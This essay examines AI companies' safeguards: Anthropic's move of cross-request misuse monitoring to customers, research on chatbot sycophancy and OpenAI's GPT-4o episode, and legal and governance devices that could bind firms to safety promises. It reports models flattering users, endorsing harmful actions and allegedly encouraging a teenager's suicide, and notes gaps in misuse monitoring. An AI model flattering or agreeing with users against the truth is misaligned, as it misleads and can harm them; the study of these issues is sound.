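The 30-day rule remains the default for these models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, eligible organisations can avoid it by using EFS, but they lose some features, such as sending requests in large batches.

| Arrangement | Who keeps the conversations | What the software can detect | Who can investigate by reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier zero data retention | Nobody, once the provider has answered | Misuse within one request | Nobody at the provider |
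| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon's and Google's platforms | Patterns across requests | A few approved reviewers, if the software flags a conversation |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer | Patterns across requests | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Patterns across related requests | The customer's staff |

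### Did the safeguard survive the move?

EFS allows more monitoring than the zero-retention agreements that customers had before June, since its software can compare requests sent weeks apart. The customer may also be better than Anthropic at judging an alert. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. That person might be an attacker or a tester the company hired to find weaknesses. The company's security team can ask a colleague which it is, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess.

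A strict safeguard also protects nobody if customers avoid it. Forlini reports that companies worried about their data have become more interested in AI models they can download and run themselves. A firm that left Anthropic for such a model would escape Anthropic's monitoring, so a slightly weaker safeguard that more firms accept might catch more attacks.

EFS is weaker when the customer has little reason to act on an alert. A bank will want to know if a thief is using its account against it. But if one of its employees uses Claude to break into a stranger's computers, the bank might prefer to deal with the matter quietly, or it might have too few staff to investigate. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what would happen if a customer ignored an alert, whereas OpenAI at least gets a signal it can act on.

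Anthropic also learns less from attacks under EFS, because its reviewers no longer read the flagged conversations and it doesn't use them to train its detection software. Anthropic wrote that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. An attack spread across several companies' accounts may also be harder to recognise if each company's records are stored separately and only that company's staff can read them.

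The clearest loss for safety came while customers were waiting for EFS. From 1 September, less than three weeks after calling storage essential, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. When it announced this, it wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient" to catch the most sophisticated misuse. So for almost twelve weeks, Anthropic protected against misuse by those customers with a method it considered inadequate.

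The gap may have done no harm. Large, regulated companies are unlikely to be the most dangerous users, and Fable kept its other safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Attackers may have avoided those models because of their safeguards, or Anthropic may have failed to detect their activity. The report's findings also end before the twelve weeks in question.

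Anthropic therefore moved most of the safeguard to its customers, but it weakened the part that protects outsiders. Customers also have to take some of their added privacy on trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to unlock a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. When that article appeared, shortly before the September announcement, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

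### Why people trust a chatbot that flatters them

The security chiefs who objected to Anthropic's rule understood what it did, but people who ask a chatbot for advice about their lives may not notice when it misleads them. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Myra Cheng, a Stanford University computer scientist, and her co-authors studied this tendency in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, about 800 participants each talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own life. The researchers had set up one version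 to take the participant's side and another to be less agreeable.

An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, gives effect sizes for the first two experiments. People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people who used the other version, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants instead imagined themselves in a written scenario, the differences were 62 and 28 per cent. Yet people rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use that chatbot again. They also trusted it more, and thought it about as objective as the other one.

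These are differences in average ratings soon after a single conversation. They do not show whether people would have come back, or whether they damaged their relationships. But trust rose as the advice got worse, which is a serious problem for a company that measures its trustworthiness by asking users how much they trust it.

Steve Rathje and his co-authors found something similar in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and their opinions became more extreme and more certain after talking to them. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the ones that challenged them highly biased. A company could therefore lose a reputation for fairness by making its model more willing to disagree.

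Flattery can lower customers' trust as well as raise it. *Flattering to Deceive* (María Victoria Carro, 2024) found that people answering factual questions with a chatbot's help trusted a sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. They could check those answers, but nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, 2025) found in an experiment with 224 people that agreeing with users lowered their trust in a chatbot that was already friendly, because it seemed less genuine, but raised their trust in a less friendly one. Flattery seems to increase customers' trust unless they recognise it, in which case their trust falls.

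### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI has faced complaints from users about both too much flattery and too little. The ChatGPT update that flattered people excessively in April 2025 was a new version of the model GPT-4o. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and promised to test future models for sycophancy before releasing them.

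OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic answers to less than 6 per cent of questions designed to provoke flattery, down from 14.5 per cent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some called the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again. A week later the company made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

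Warmth and honesty can be hard to combine. In a 2025 paper, Lujain Ibrahim and her co-authors trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad.

Users had other reasons to want GPT-4o back. Some preferred its creative writing, and others had built their working habits around it. Suddenly removing a product can upset people who depend on it, even if the replacement is safer. But OpenAI restored a model it had good reason to think was more sycophantic than its replacement, and did so for the customers most attached to it.

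Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and they alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits, filed in November, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI had meanwhile begun to pass some sensitive conversations to more cautious models, and GPT-4o's admirers objected to that too.

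OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it. By then, the company said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day. A small, devoted group of customers had kept it available, probably because they complained loudly and paid for subscriptions. If GPT-5 kept some users from becoming dependent on a chatbot, those users had no reason to write to OpenAI about it.

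### When customers improve a safeguard

A company that competes on trust has to care about what its customers notice, so it can lose trust by adding a useful safeguard and gain trust by removing one. Anthropic's customers noticed that it was storing their data, and GPT-4o's users noticed that a familiar voice had gone. Neither group could see any attack or bad decision that these changes prevented.

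Even so, customers' objections can improve a safeguard. Anthropic's customers told it what it needed to know to design EFS. A bank that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its clients and change their contracts. Law firms and drug companies have rules about who may read privileged documents or safety reports, and already employ people who are allowed to read them. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had designed ways to look for patterns across requests without their staff reading the conversations. Without pressure from customers, Anthropic might have kept a rule that protected privacy less and that many firms refused to accept.

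This worked because the customers wanted much of the same protection that Anthropic did. They feared stolen passwords and rogue AI agents, so the two sides mostly disagreed about who should hold the data. The customers also had security experts who could suggest another way to provide that protection. Most people who use a chatbot for advice have neither advantage, and someone who enjoys being told they are right is unlikely to ask for a model that argues with them.

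An AI company could still learn more from those users by asking them a month later whether the advice had helped. A thumbs-up straight after an answer mostly records how the answer felt, but after a month some users would know how the quarrel with their sister turned out. The company would get fewer answers and wait longer for them, and it still wouldn't hear the sister's opinion.

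## What can bind a company to its promises?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had kept the power to do so. A law, a contract, an ownership structure or an outside check can take away some of that power. How strongly each one binds a company depends on who can enforce it, whether the company can revoke it, and which promises it covers.

### Giving up the choice

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by limiting their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises, using the example of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises to keep quiet, but both men know he will have every reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggested that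 the victim confess to a crime of his own, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that he too has something to lose.

Similarly, companies make themselves believable by accepting that others can sue them. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since few people would lend money to a company they could not sue.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies promises between firms in which one side posts a "hostage", something valuable that it loses if it backs out. Suppose a supplier spends 60 on equipment useful only for one customer's order, then needs another 40 to fill the order, and charges 100. If the goods' value to the customer falls to 70, the customer will cancel, even though filling the order would cost only 40 more. If the customer has posted a hostage worth 60, cancelling costs it 60, so it will take the goods whenever they are worth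 more than 40. The supplier can then safely buy the equipment.

Williamson added that the best hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. Otherwise the holder has a reason to invent a breach so it can keep the hostage. For example, if an AI company agreed to pay its rivals whenever it broke a safety promise, the rivals would gain by accusing it falsely.

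A hostage can be added to the earlier condition for keeping a promise. A company that saves *c* by skipping its safety tests, and faces a chance *q* of discovery, will run them if

*c* ≤ *q* × (*dV* + *h*),

where *dV* is the later profit it would lose and *h* is the hostage. If *dV* is 90 and the chance of discovery is one in twenty, reputation alone supports a cost of 4.5. To support a cost of 20, the hostage must be worth 310. A race to build AGI can shrink *dV*, but it does not shrink a fine or a deposit, provided that someone can collect it before the race ends.

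Anthropic pledged nothing that it would forfeit if it broke its Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. It cites a critic who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Ulysses' crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, but Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company could stop the change.

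### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It explains in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a defence if shareholders complain that they gave up profit for safety.

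The same status does little to make directors choose safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A hospital attacked by someone using Claude could not sue under this law. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

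Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide more accountability. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees elected one of five directors at first and a majority later. They now elect four of seven. The founders received their own special share just before the company went public.

| Who holds the shares | What they can do | Main limit |
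|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elect and remove four of seven directors | No vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven founders (Class F) | Cast 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | Cast the other 49.9% | They cannot outvote the founders |
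| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Vote on a few specified matters | No share of profits |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | Receive the same share of profits as Class A | Generally no vote |

Public investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to drop a costly commitment by electing new directors. But they can sell their shares, which matters to a company that needs capital. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

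The founders face much weaker limits than the investors do. When most founders agree on how to vote their special share, they decide most matters that come to a shareholder vote. When they cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock, and they would keep these votes even after giving away 98 per cent. The pledge weakens their financial reason to break a promise, but it also leaves them with less money at stake if a breach damages the company.

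The Trust also does not run the company. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the Trust acts through the directors it elects, who can outvote the others on any question that reaches the board.

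Executives might release a dangerous model without consulting the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on such questions.

The Trust can also lose its majority by neglecting to fill a seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026), noted that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in October, a month before the company went public. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, Amodei could break a tie as chief executive.

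It is harder to work out who can overrule the Trust. Under the charter that loops examined, nobody could convert the Trust's special share without the trustees' consent, so loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In 2023 Anthropic had described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust restrains investors and perhaps a divided leadership, but not founders whose employees support them.

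According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Frazier calls reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four who held seats in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

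Anthropic's founders have also planned for their own departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the founders' special share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company after the share lapses.

Anthropic has accepted obligations that make a pause harder. It owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing power, in the twelve months from the end of September, and about $900 billion in total over a much longer period. Its suppliers can enforce their contracts, and a long pause would reduce the revenue that pays them. In Williamson's terms, these contracts are a large hostage for Anthropic's promise to grow, while it has posted almost none for its promises to slow down.

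### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

OpenAI also has a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove all its directors despite owning only 26 per cent of the business. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI signed an agreement in return for the attorney general of California not opposing its restructuring. The agreement gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

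On paper, this is a stronger device than Anthropic's. It specifies the decision it covers, and a public official outside the company can hold OpenAI to it. But under OpenAI's policy, unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces his conflict of interest.

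OpenAI's history shows that legal power over a company may not be enough to control it. Its non-profit board had the legal right to fire Altman, and did so in November 2023. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Fortune describes safety as reportedly part of the reason for the firing, but an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors could not use their power without risking the company they were supposed to govern. Any board or trust that tried to stop a popular chief executive at an AI company might face the same threat, because skilled staff can easily find other jobs.

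Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is an older example of a company with a protected board. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept authority over its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories, and seven American states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board members "could do whatever they wanted" and were hard to remove. The board held to its position, but in 2022 Unilever got around it by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the settlements.

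### When a marketing claim becomes a liability

American consumer protection law can turn an advertisement into an enforceable promise. The FTC can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to deceive. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order, typically for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

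State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. The jury set penalties of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The act allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000 violations. The total was large for a case about safety claims, but Meta took in that much from advertising in little more than a day in 2021.

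The New Mexico case also shows how a lawsuit can raise the chance that a broken promise is detected. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children, and the state's lawyers could compare Meta's public statements with internal documents that customers cannot see. If an AI company advertised tests that it had not run, a court could make it produce the records, though someone would first have to suspect the company.

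These laws work best against false statements about what a company is doing now. Vague claims are harder to challenge because courts tend to treat phrases like "committed to safety" as ordinary sales talk. A company that openly changes its policy before acting differently usually hasn't deceived anyone.

Promises that customers have already paid for are an exception. The pest control company Orkin had sold termite treatments with a lifetime guarantee that customers could renew each year for a fixed fee. In 1980 it raised the fee for about 207,000 customers. Orkin told them about the increase, but the FTC ruled it unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. An AI company could bind itself in a similar way by writing a safety commitment into its customers' contracts. Anthropic made its promise to pause in a policy document, which customers had not paid for.

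California went further with SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes hidden breaches more likely to come out. A developer that ignored its published framework could therefore break the law even if no customer had read the framework.

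A developer may still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. California therefore makes a promise enforceable only for as long as the company keeps it in the framework. The company can also choose which promises to put under the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

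The penalty is small too. Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales. Such a fine hardly changes *h* in the formula for hostages, so most of its force must come from the publicity. Companies may also respond by promising less, because a lawyer who knows that the state can enforce a sentence will prefer "we may pause" to "we will pause".

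### Investors as enforcers

Once Anthropic sold shares to the public, its investors gained rights too. The company is liable for materially false statements in its prospectus, even if it made them innocently. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless about the truth. They can recover much larger sums than California can, because damages depend on how far the share price falls. If a lie about safety came out and cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose $75 billion, although they could recover only part of that.

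Warning investors about a risk does not always protect a company from a lawsuit. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. Shareholders argued that the warning was misleading because Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. In 2023 a federal appeals court let that part of their lawsuit go ahead, and the Supreme Court later left the ruling in place. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could not safely warn that its safeguards "might" fail if it already knew that they had.

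But investors can only hold a company to being honest about safety. They can sue if Anthropic hides a weak safeguard from them, but not simply because it has one. Harm to outsiders matters to their claim only if it lowers the share price. Investors also have no claim if the company announces that it is dropping a costly safeguard and the price rises.

### Courts and the people harmed

The law of negligence at least gives outsiders a claim. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung to explain how it could apply. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers have promised a certain test and carry it out, the test can become the standard for everyone, including developers that never promised it.

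The standard of care can also fall. The leading developers now make their safeguards depend on what rivals do, so a defendant could argue that this is normal practice. A court need not accept that argument. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can take less care than it should.

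Victims bring negligence claims after the harm and have to show that the developer's carelessness caused it. That might be possible after a cyberattack with good records, but it would be much harder if a criminal had used several models. No company could pay for the worst disasters that AI developers describe. Once the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, the risk of even greater damage does not give the company more incentive to be careful.

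### Evaluators with an employee's access

Most of these laws depend on someone finding out what happened inside the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery" (Gadinis, 2026). One such mechanism is the embedded evaluator, the term Amodei used in his September plan for an outsider with employee-like access. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

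Employee-like access could reveal breaches that tests on a finished product cannot. A customer can send Claude a dangerous question and see whether it refuses. Someone with employee-like access could also see whether staff ran a promised test, how long they spent on it, and whether a manager dismissed the result.

Access for evaluators strengthens a promise more when they can publish what they find. Suppose an evaluator would notice a skipped test 80 per cent of the time, and the developer would lose 90 in later profits if customers found out but would face no fine. If the evaluator could tell the public, the developer would bear a cost of up to 72 to keep its promise. If the developer could veto publication and customers had only their usual one-in-twenty chance of finding out, the limit would be 4.5. A right to report to a regulator would help even without publication, but only if the developer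 had broken a rule the regulator could enforce.

METR used Anthropic's unredacted August risk report to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The estimate gives an idea of what a partly independent reader can add, but it was uncomfortable rather than scandalous, so it did not severely test whether Anthropic would let an evaluator publish something that could stop a release.

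Anthropic chose to admit evaluators and could ask them to leave. If the evaluators were free to announce their departure, the public would learn that something had changed, and Anthropic would lose some of its trust. American nuclear power stations have a firmer arrangement, because government inspectors work at each plant full time and the owner cannot refuse them. The regulator publishes the inspectors' findings and limits how long each may stay at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Amodei has asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators at AI companies, which would take away Anthropic's power to remove them.

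### Auditors and who pays them

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a more conventional check. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start before they know exactly what to check against. Unlike an auditor, who typically visits to compare a company's records with a standard, an embedded evaluator stays and may notice problems that no standard mentions.

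When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, many of whom reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

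Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so assigning auditors at random might improve AI audits less than it improved pollution audits in Gujarat. Still, the experiment suggests that an audit may not make a broken promise much more likely to be detected unless someone other than the company chooses, pays and checks the auditor. A company can also leave a voluntary accord, though it would have to explain why to a government that buys its products and can restrict its business.

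The table compares the devices on enforcement, revocation and coverage.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Can the company revoke it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with enough stock | Not without a shareholder vote | The general balance between profit and public benefit |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, through directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it, in Mowshowitz's reading | Decisions that reach the board |
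| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, backed by an agreement with California | Not without breaking that agreement | Model releases and safety procedures |
| Consumer law | The FTC and state attorneys general | No, but it can change most promises openly | Claims that matter to customers |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | No, but it can rewrite its framework | Catastrophic risk |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal regulator | No, but it can announce a new policy | Statements that matter to investors |
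| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic itself | Yes | Whatever the evaluators can see |
| The Accord's auditors | The White House, by informal pressure | Yes | Mainly internal controls |

Laws and outside checks mostly deal with companies that break promises in secret. They do little when a company withdraws a promise publicly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, because there is nothing hidden to expose. Only OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust could block such a withdrawal. Unlike encryption such as Signal's, both depend on a few people being willing to confront management.

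### Does binding one company help its rivals?

The main objection to all of these devices is that they restrain only the companies that accept them. Wildeford describes AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cutting corners but all would be better off if nobody did. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both test their models thoroughly and 6 if neither does. If only one tests, it earns 4 and the other earns 12. A developer that binds itself to test will earn 4, because its rival can skip the tests and earn 12 instead of 10. The rival gains customers and perhaps the lead, and half the models on the market are still poorly tested. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

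A law that fines any developer 3 for skipping the tests changes the result. A developer facing a careful rival then earns 10 by testing and 9 by skipping. It earns 4 by testing and 3 by skipping if its rival is careless. Each developer does better by testing, whatever the other does, so both test and earn 10. The fine is much smaller than the 6 that a lone careful developer would lose, because it only has to outweigh the gain from skipping the tests. Amodei makes essentially this argument when he asks for laws on testing, embedded evaluators and speed.

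The rule has to cover every developer that matters. SB 53 requires only companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, so a well-funded newcomer with few sales is exempt. American law also has limited reach over a foreign developer that releases its model for anyone to download. And politicians may make the rule too weak or repeal it, leaving a company that had waited for the law with no commitment of its own.

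Without waiting for a law, several developers could sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed, so that none is bound while its named rivals are free. Each would pay a deposit into a public fund and lose it if it broke the agreement. Because the fund would keep the money, no signer could gain a rival's deposit by accusing it falsely. The developers would probably need the government's permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. An independent arbitrator could decide whether a signer had broken the agreement, whereas Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions in its current promises apply.
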